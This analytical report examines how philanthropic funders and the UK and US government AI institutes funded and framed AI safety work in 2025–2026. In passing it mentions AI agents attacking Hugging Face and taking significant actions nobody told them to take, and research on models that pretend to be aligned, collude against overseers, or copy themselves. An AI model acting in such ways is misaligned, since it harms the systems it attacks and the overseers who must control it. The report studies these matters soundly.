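The 2025 paper counts fit this explanation less well. All three companies could read the same published results, but Anthropic's safety papers rose from 11 to 20 while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9 and Google DeepMind's from 11 to 9. Each company also has private evidence from its own models, so they could still have been responding to evidence. The counts end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they can't show whether that attack changed what the companies published.

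## Where philanthropic money went

Much of the safety research done outside companies depends on a few private donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete list of funders. Manifund runs a website where donors fund proposals that people post. The bulletin's figures, as of 1 November 2026, mix published grants with estimates.

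| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The public database omits some very large grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | The 2026 figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Some grants are not about AI |
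| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure is an upper limit and includes animal welfare |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | It has published no totals for its 2026 calls |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | The successor has published no grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | It has published no list of AI safety grantees |

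Longview advises rich donors on where to give, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals, until it closed in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

Manifund's full list has 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total.

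The 2026 column consists mostly of plans, and plans in this field have proved both far too low and far too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to give out $14–28 million, then recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not named the recipients.

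Coefficient Giving's own documents allow a closer check. They support three different totals for 2025, depending on what counts:

- $157 million for technical AI safety, in more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).
- $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building together, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).
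- $409 million in the public grants database, which Manifund reached by adding two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general.

Some of the $409 million may therefore have little to do with AI. But the database is also missing a lot of money. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million to AI work in August 2026 alone, while in mid-October the database listed only $287 million for the two funds in the whole year. It did not include the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Older entries also change, and the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell by $12 million in two weeks.

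A multi-year commitment is also larger than what the grantee receives in the first year. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million for October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of that and probably the first instalment. Part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 is therefore for 2027 and 2028.

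The same money can be counted twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and Manifund's list includes both funders. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its last money into Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round that is also on the list. These overlaps have little effect on the total, since leaving out BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund entirely would lower the 2026 figure by less than 4%. Double counting is a bigger concern with Longview, because it mostly recommends grants that other donors pay for, and those donors may report them too.

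Adding up what grantees announce would be worse, because it would count some grants twice. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research non-profit thanks Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, for commitments made in 2025, and those three funders already count these grants.

### What Coefficient Giving paid for

Few funders publish enough detail to break down their spending by subject. Manifund's grants database, Trace, covers $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, but AI assigned most of its subject tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Coefficient Giving is the only large funder for which a rough breakdown over time exists.

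Part of the series comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a forum post written before the year was over. The post takes the grants filed under AI risk in the grants database, excludes those for policy work, and sorts the rest by subject, usually from the grant's name alone. When the post was written, the funder had made $28 million of technical grants in 2024, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks.

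| Coefficient Giving's spending, $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants except evaluations (forum analysis) | 62 | 43 | 11, projected | – | – |
| Technical AI safety (its own figures) | – | – | 46 | 157 | – |
| Technical safety, security and field-building (its own figures) | – | – | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000, expected |
| Biosecurity (its own figures) | – | – | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |

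The forum analysis's projection for 2024 was too low. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), by the organisation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put technical grants for the whole year at roughly $50 million, about half of it for benchmarks. That leaves $21–25 million for everything else, so spending outside evaluations fell by about 60–65% from 2022, rather than the 83% projected. This estimate is approximate because the forum analysis counted some field-building as technical work, which Berger's figure may not, and the database generally omits money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

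Much of the shift to evaluations came from Open Philanthropy's decision in November 2023 to fund benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform difficult real-world tasks. It closed the call for proposals the following July after granting $25 million. Open Philanthropy said it was responding to a disagreement among experts. After GPT-4, some expected agents to outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the dispute because most tested chatbots on self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could show whether agents were close to replacing workers, causing large-scale destruction or speeding up research.

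The call's eligibility rules excluded benchmarks of fairness, ethics or values. They also excluded benchmarks of alignment, or of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the funder wanted to know what agents can do when they don't refuse. The rules therefore ruled out most work on present harms, but also much of the work on misalignment and misuse. A companion call for research on the real-world impacts of language models closed after Coefficient Giving had made only $2 million in grants, which may reflect a shortage of good proposals as much as a lack of interest.

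Two calls that followed in early 2025 focused more openly on catastrophe. In its call on evaluations, Open Philanthropy required each benchmark to measure something relevant to a global catastrophic risk. It wanted tests of AI systems' ability to do AI research, master hostile environments, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. One reason was that models were close to the maximum score on some existing tests. Another was that AI companies had promised to act when a model crossed a capability threshold, and they need good measurements to keep that promise.

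The larger call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, set aside about $40 million to spend over five months. It opened with the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them". Open Philanthropy favoured eight of the 21 research areas, including experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned and ways to catch AIs that work together against their overseers. Only one area, removing dangerous knowledge such as virology from a model, is plainly about misuse, and it is not one of the eight. None of the 21 areas is about discrimination or privacy.

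In just over a year, the emphasis had moved from measuring what AI can do to stopping it from pursuing the wrong aims. Some of the change had little to do with estimates of danger. The grantmaker acknowledged in the call that its list is "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim to rank research by importance. A grantmaker with different technical staff would presumably have produced a different list.

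### Stated reasons and the dates

Coefficient Giving has a better record than most institutions of writing down its reasons beforehand. It began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that such technology could be catastrophic through misuse or a major accident. ChatGPT and the extinction statement can't have caused this commitment, because it predates them, but they could have changed its size.

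Grant sizes don't follow public attention in any simple way. Attention to AI risk jumped in 2023, but the funder's technical grants outside evaluations fell that year and again in 2024. The Future Fund had just collapsed, which left the field with less money and should have made each remaining grant more valuable. Berger said there was less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and regretted that the Paris summit of early 2025 had sidelined the subject. But technical grants more than tripled in 2025.

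Berger attributed the slow years to failed attempts to hire senior staff and disappointing results from earlier grants. In retrospect, he thought the organisation had been too slow to see that better models were making safety experiments more productive. The March 2026 letter gives the same reason for the increase, and adds that the shortage was now of money and trained people rather than useful research directions. In the allocation model's terms, the funder attributes the increase mostly to tractability.

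A delayed effect of salience would look nearly the same in the funding record. If the events of 2023 had persuaded the funder to spend more, it would first have needed to recruit grantmakers, and the money would have appeared about when it did. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which covers 323 events in the field's history since 2005, similarly concludes that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. The drop in funding before 2025 therefore rules out a fast response to salience but not a slow one.

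The donors' finances explain a good part of the growth. Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, while its spending on AI safety rose 2.1-fold. The larger budget accounts for a factor of roughly 1.5, and AI safety's larger share of that budget accounts for the remaining 1.4. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, intends to spend their fortune within their lifetimes and was already accelerating its giving. Biosecurity grants grew about as fast as AI grants, so AI's share of the two combined was 85% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. A change in framing that moved this funder's money from biological risk to AI should have raised that share.

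The surge in 2026 is harder to explain. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to start new organisations is slow, but by September it was on track to nearly triple. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the funder's exceptional month followed in August. The funder can move that fast, since it approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. But it had announced the Resolution grant in July, so the expansion had probably begun before the attack.

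The September statement mentions the attack only because a grantee helped investigate it. The reasons it gives are faster progress in AI capabilities, coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and the writer's own daily use of the technology. These are reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, which makes safety work more urgent but doesn't necessarily make disaster more likely. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives the same reasoning for early-stage grants. Under this strategy, a funder can spend more on a risk because it expects new donors, even if its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

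### Old donors and new ones

Most of the money comes from established funders, which suggests that headlines did not fill the field with new donors. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund all date from 2019 or earlier, and they provided about 95% of the 2025 total on Manifund's list. They account for about 74% of the money expected in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for just over half of the rest.

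This is evidence against the idea that attention brought in new donors on a large scale, at least before 2026. It is weaker evidence on whether attention made existing donors more generous, and their records differ too much for one answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so Tallinn's giving hardly responded to the field's most eventful years. The total rose to $64 million in 2026 because a second donor, Moskovitz, gave $29 million, while Tallinn gave $34 million. The fund divided that round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, which are not risk categories, so the split doesn't show how much went to misuse or misalignment.

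The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, then made only 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. These funders' totals diverged even though they all had access to the same research and news, which shows how much giving depends on a donor's fortune and on having staff who can approve grants.

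Newer funders show their preferences more clearly in the categories they choose. Schmidt Sciences, which supports academic research, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, then opened calls for proposals on trustworthy AI, interpretability and safety among multiple AI agents. The foundation is mainly interested in beneficial uses of AI, and these subjects suit university scientists. A fund started by the German investor Jan Beckers covers loss of control, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, as well as concentrated power and AI's gradual effects on human development. Macroscopic covers both misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

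The OpenAI Foundation has the most money and, as a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the most awkward position. Newsday (2025) reported that the foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience but had not said how quickly it would spend the money. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides resilience into biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people.

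Evidence supports all four categories, including the inconclusive biological-weapons tests of 2025 and the lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers. The list would also suit a company that wanted to reduce its legal and political exposure. It omits discrimination and misinformation, which more obviously concern the product's everyday behaviour. The OpenAI Foundation argues that companies' own spending on model safety isn't enough and that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate models. It has not published a list of grantees, which would show whether it pays evaluators who are free to criticise OpenAI.

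Coefficient Giving has taken more visible steps to limit such conflicts of interest. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures donate any equity from their for-profit AI investments to a malaria charity by default, so that their policy grants do not depend on companies' share prices.

So far the OpenAI Foundation has disclosed more about funding that has little to do with risk. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports $40.5 million for 208 American community organisations and $9.5 million for groups that use AI to help people. The foundation has committed another $50 million to the fund, which is part of a plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year across health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes. The $1 billion should therefore not be included in a total for AI safety.

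Some philanthropic money pays for the framing of AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, listed eight grants worth $7.1 million for 2025. Its only open programme in late 2026 funds people who make media about AI safety, and it gives priority to content about companies racing to replace workers, escalating harms and loss of control. If such content makes a risk more prominent and donors then spend more on it, that prominence is partly the result of earlier donations.

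### Foundations that fund work on present harms

A different group of foundations treats AI as an issue of rights, democracy and work. In November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit, ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, MacArthur and Omidyar led a second coalition of ten, Humanity AI, which pledged $500 million over five years.

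These pledges aren't comparable with grants already made, and they cover much more than documented harms. The Humanity AI coalition, for example, also supports education and culture. Spread evenly, its pledge comes to $100 million a year, which is a little over a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, and about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

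These sums give only limited support to the distraction explanation. Money for work on present harms grew in absolute terms after extinction became front-page news. The first pledge coincided with the summit that was supposed to have drawn attention elsewhere, which suggests that rising interest in AI helped both camps. The two camps also have largely separate donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn were not going to fund projects on hiring discrimination, so their grants to alignment research took little money directly from that work. Distraction could still have reduced the share of money going to present harms, since the balance has probably shifted towards catastrophic risk as Coefficient Giving has expanded. It could also influence donors who have yet to choose a cause, an effect that would probably show up in the expected wave of new philanthropy.

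Coefficient Giving described its AI programme in terms of large-scale risk both before and after late 2022. The work it funded shifted from training researchers and supporting early research centres to benchmarks, and then to experiments on misaligned behaviour. The programme was never designed to cover present harms, so they did not lose a place in it.

The groups overlap. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation belongs to both public-interest coalitions, but its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading scientists together to work on reducing AI risks. The foundation filed the 2025 grant of $300,000 under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant of $150,000 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Sorting Packard's spending by its own headings would therefore show a new grant for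 democracy and rights in 2026, although the foundation had only moved an existing safety project to a different heading.

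## The UK and US government institutes before and after they were renamed

In 2025 the UK and US governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of their institute for studying advanced AI, the UK in February and the US in June. No single published finding about AI risk explains either date, so the renamings are the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of names. If an institute's name affects its work, the two institutes' funding, staff and research should have shifted afterwards to match their new names.

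### What the UK institute has had to spend

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce of 2023. Ministers have announced its funding in lump sums that cover different periods, so its yearly budget has to be calculated from those totals.

| Announced | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for the taskforce | Not fixed |
| 2025 | £66 million | One year | £66 million |
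| June 2025 | £240 million | Probably four years from April 2026 | £60 million |
| October 2026 | An extra £120 million | Announced as a total | Unknown |

The £66 million figure comes from the institute's website. The £240 million comes from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it as part of a £2 billion AI plan, and Highways Magazine gives the plan's years as 2026–27 to 2029–30, so it would average £60 million a year. A later figure is consistent with that average. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million, or roughly £60 million.

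The first long-term settlement after the renaming was therefore slightly smaller per year than the budget it replaced. The big increase came 20 months after the renaming, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. This would raise the average to £100 million a year if spread over the three years from April 2027.

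By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The AFP news agency's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, described the new funding in the context of growing concern about incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the word "security" alone had made the institute easier to fund, some increase should have appeared in June 2025, though a tight spending round could have hidden a small effect. The word may still have helped ministers argue for the funding after the incidents.

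The same Budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such incidents are close to what researchers call misalignment, though the funding is labelled as security. The Treasury's list of AI security measures also includes £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Counting the laboratory would inflate any total for risk research, because its work is more a use of AI than a study of AI's dangers. The list has no item on discrimination.

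### The argument over the new name

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK institute in 2023, he promised it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. His government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities: capabilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control.

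Peter Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the institute's work "won't change", while his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

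The government's accounts did not quite match. A spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". Ten days after the announcement, Kyle said more mildly in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the team's work "doesn't centre on" such questions. In a letter to the committee chair the same day, he wrote that the institute "will not focus" on them. He had also promised a "renewed focus" on security and a new criminal-misuse team, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's work staying the same.

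The department's version describes the institute's research fairly accurately. The first test results the institute published, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, agents and the ease of defeating safeguards, but not discrimination. But it leaves out part of the institute's mandate, because Sunak had publicly named bias and his government had made effects on society one of four priorities. The institute had barely begun to keep the promise that critics were defending. Dropping it was still a loss, because a stated priority gives staff a reason to ask for posts and outsiders a standard to hold the institute to.

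Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had launched that programme in October 2023 with up to £400,000 in total for the winners, about 0.6% of the institute's budget for a single year. It was not new money to make up for the narrower remit. Andy Burnham's government disbanded the department in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports new homes for the institute, the research councils, the digital service and the Sovereign AI Unit, but does not mention the work on fairness.

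Kyle also wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey. His better argument was that capabilities relevant to national security had risen. The institute's own measurements support this for cyberattacks: models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as cited in CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. But a rise over two years doesn't explain why the name changed in a particular week, and the institute was already testing for cyber capabilities under its old name.

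A later case shows that the wording of a remit may matter little to people who are already being harmed. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images (the exchange is in Westminster Brief). Some such images would fall within the new remit, which covers child sexual abuse. Just before Dodds spoke, a minister had answered another member by pointing to regulation at the point of use and new powers over chatbots. Dodds was arguing for mandatory vetting, without which the institute could have produced more findings under a wider remit but could not have stopped a release.

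### What the institute worked on afterwards

In May 2025, three months after it was renamed, the institute published a research agenda. Its headings can be roughly matched to the 2023 priorities.

| Priority in 2023 | Research areas in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities that could help build weapons or attack computer systems | Dual-use science, cyber misuse and criminal misuse |
| Effects on society | Societal resilience and human influence |
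| Safety and security of AI systems | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control and alignment |

The UK institute kept all four priorities in some form. The clear addition is a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. This team is the best evidence that the new name came with new work, but it is a modest change for an institute that had more than 100 technical staff by 2025–26, according to DSIT, the department that then ran it. TechRadar's headline at the time, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, described a much larger change than the agenda shows.

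The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society, although the subject changed. Its researchers took part in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 British participants talked with 19 language models about political issues. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so this is in effect research on misinformation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also looked at how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support. Persuasion and emotional reliance can both be described as ways an AI system acts on the public, so they fit a security institute fairly easily. Discrimination by a lender's or employer's software fits much less well, and the new agenda has no heading for it.

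The Center for AI Policy had feared that security language would push out the study of AI systems that fail without an attacker. At the British institute the opposite seems to have happened:

- Two weeks before the change of name, institute staff and outside researchers had published a sketch of how a developer could argue that a model is safe to use even if it is working against its operators.
- Kyle's statement of 24 February 2025 warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.
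- In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves without help.
- In May 2025 its alignment team published its own research plan, and later that year the institute set up the Alignment Project, the fund to which OpenAI would contribute. The institute's first grant fund under the new name had already listed human oversight of autonomous systems beside misuse, as SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported.
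- In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "looking closely at the question of alignment" and that the government supported this in particular (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

Several of these items are statements by ministers, who have reasons to describe the institute as covering everything. The publications and the fund are better evidence because they took staff time and money. None of these items shows what fraction of staff worked on misalignment before and after the renaming. A headcount by team would be better evidence than any of them.

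Job advertisements are a partial substitute, since employers write them for applicants rather than MPs. In 2025 the institute was recruiting for work on alignment and control as well as criminal misuse. But an advertisement shows only that a post was open, not how large the team was.

Senior appointments leaned towards security and government. The interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, according to *AI Security Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which reproduces an encyclopedia entry from early 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2026 she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). But Ian Hogarth, who had led the 2023 taskforce,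 chaired the institute both before and after the change of name.

Ministers did not always describe the institute's remit in terms of security. Asked in July 2025 how it differed from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national body for data science and AI, the minister Feryal Clark said the government had set up the AI Security Institute to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025)), a description that would also have fit its old name.

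Although "security" had replaced "safety" in the institute's name, its most prominent subject by late 2026 was loss of control, the danger that "safety" had suggested in 2023. In a letter to Prime Minister Burnham dated 29 November, the institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that this remained "highly uncertain". It added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Burnham read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). His office then assigned the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The proposed standards start from the idea that AI should do what people want and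 that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.

### The American institute under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The January 2026 spending agreement sets the same ceiling for the renamed institute, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work (Federal Budget IQ). Gates and Szakal, who oversee NIST's budget and planning, put the institute's actual base budget at $11 million.

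The US institute's vocabulary changed before its name did. In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent a new cooperation agreement to members of the institute's consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits. The old agreement had included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. The new one left out all three and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also no longer encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, or asked for tools to trace and label AI-generated content.

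NIST reportedly removed the terms from its own list of expected skills. That is a strong hint to anyone who wants to stay in the consortium, but it is not an order to stop using the words, as some accounts have described it. The change also affected the work itself, because a researcher who had planned to trace deepfakes under the agreement could not keep that task by renaming it. The report doesn't show what members did next, so it is evidence of pressure on research but not of a change in research.

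Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and offered no new estimate of any risk. He still made the centre responsible for testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, the same kinds of danger covered by a government taskforce that the institute had led since November 2024. The main new duties were to examine rival countries' AI systems and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The centre's best-known publication under its new name compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones.

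In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Neither misalignment nor discrimination had its own focus area. The list differed sharply from the British agenda of ten months earlier, although both governments had access to the same published research.

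*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, raising the centre's share of the laboratory budget from 1.3% to 3.8%. The request's stated purpose was to promote innovation and America's "technological and marketplace dominance" by testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing Chinese models.

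An administration hostile to "AI safety" asked for two and a half times the budget once it could describe the work as competition. This is the closest the US record comes to showing that framing affected funding. However, the request came in a year of fast progress in AI, which may also explain it, and a request does not guarantee an appropriation. In November 2026 the Associated Press still put the allocation at $10 million a year.

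Members of Congress showed more interest in the centre than its budget suggests. In April 2026 a group of House members (2026) urged the spending committees to fund NIST's AI work in full. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law, making it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or close.

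According to ABC News, the government hired a new director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

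By mid-October the centre also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 16 October, under that name, it and two security agencies published guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take (The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The guidance deals with loss of control, which had no heading in the centre's priorities seven months earlier. The summer's incidents explain this new attention to loss of control much better than the change of name does.

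### Institutes in other countries

Several governments kept "safety" in the names of their AI bodies, and some set up bodies with that word in the name after the UK had dropped it. The sums below are what governments announced when they set up each body or the centre it grew from.

| Institute | Money | Remit | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research, run partly through national research bodies | Synthetic content, safety of advanced models |
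| Japan, 2024 | Within the budget of a government IT agency | Guides to testing, standards | Misinformation, fairness, privacy, security |
| Singapore, 2024 | S$50 million for the university centre that took on the role | Research and testing | Evaluation, safer model design, checking AI-made content |
| France, 2025 | Existing agencies' budgets | Coordination of those agencies | National security, evaluation, support for regulators |
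| India, 2025 | Part of a national AI programme | Network of universities and other partners | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, auditing |
| Australia, announced 2025 | A$29.9 million | Testing and advice to regulators | Emerging capabilities and harms |

The institutes in Japan and India treat fairness or bias as part of safety and still do technical testing. An institute's name can be weak evidence of its focus. The *sécurité* in the French institute's title can mean either safety or security, so a French minister did not have to choose between the two words as a British minister did.

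These institutes are poor controls for the British and American cases. Most are much smaller and had published little before 2025, so they had no established programme of work to measure a change against.

### The renamings as a natural experiment

In the first year and a half after the UK institute was renamed, its average funding stayed roughly level, and its misalignment work gained a team, a research plan and an outside fund. The institute added criminal misuse to its work and formally excluded bias, on which it had published little. If the word "security" strongly affected what researchers do, the institute's work should have narrowed towards attackers, and it fairly clearly did not.

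Hogarth's claim that the focus had been on security from the start is therefore about half right. The work on weapons and cyberattacks continued throughout, but so did the work on loss of control, which most people would not have called security before 2025.

The US institute's name, vocabulary, leadership and stated purpose all changed within about five months because of Trump's election. He had revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. The new name was never used under the previous government, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the change in government. The institute's allocation has been about $10 million under all three names, which is a small hint that the name had little effect.

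A change of government also makes the British case harder to interpret, though less so than the American one. Sunak made his promise as a Conservative prime minister, and Labour had been in power for seven months when Kyle dropped the part about bias. A new government might have done that whatever the institute was called. Burnham then replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and three months later gave it the extra £120 million. The institute's proximity to the prime minister, the July attack and the institute's own warnings are all plausible causes of that increase.

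The two renamings were probably not independent of each other either. At the Paris summit in the week of Kyle's speech, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. If British ministers also chose their institute's new name partly to suit Washington, then American politics influenced both changes, and they should be treated more as one event than as two.

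Timing limits what the budgets can show about the effect of renaming the institutes. British budgets run for several years and American ones depend on Congress, so the money in 2025 partly reflects decisions made before either institute was renamed. By the time new budgets could respond, the incidents of 2026 had given both governments new evidence and new headlines. Burnham told the committee in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. In the allocation model's terms, estimated risk and salience rose together that summer, and the £120 million came after both increases.

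## What government research grants paid for

The government institutes do much of their research with their own staff, but since 2023 the American, British and Canadian governments have also paid outside researchers to work on AI safety. The funder usually publishes a call for proposals, which lists the topics it wants studied, and later a list of the projects it funded.

| Programme | Sum | Dates | Topics in the call | Topics of the awards |
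|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 | Robustness, monitoring, proof of safety | First round: mostly robots, vehicles and other automated systems |
| UK: Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million planned, at most £4 million awarded | Call in 2024, awards in 2025 | Risks to society and infrastructure, including misinformation | Health, law, finance, work, misinformation, privacy |
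| UK: Challenge Fund | £5 million | March to August 2025 | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | No published list |
| UK and partners: Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million | Call in July 2025, awards in February 2026 | Risks from misaligned AI | 60 projects, from economic theory to tests of model behaviour |
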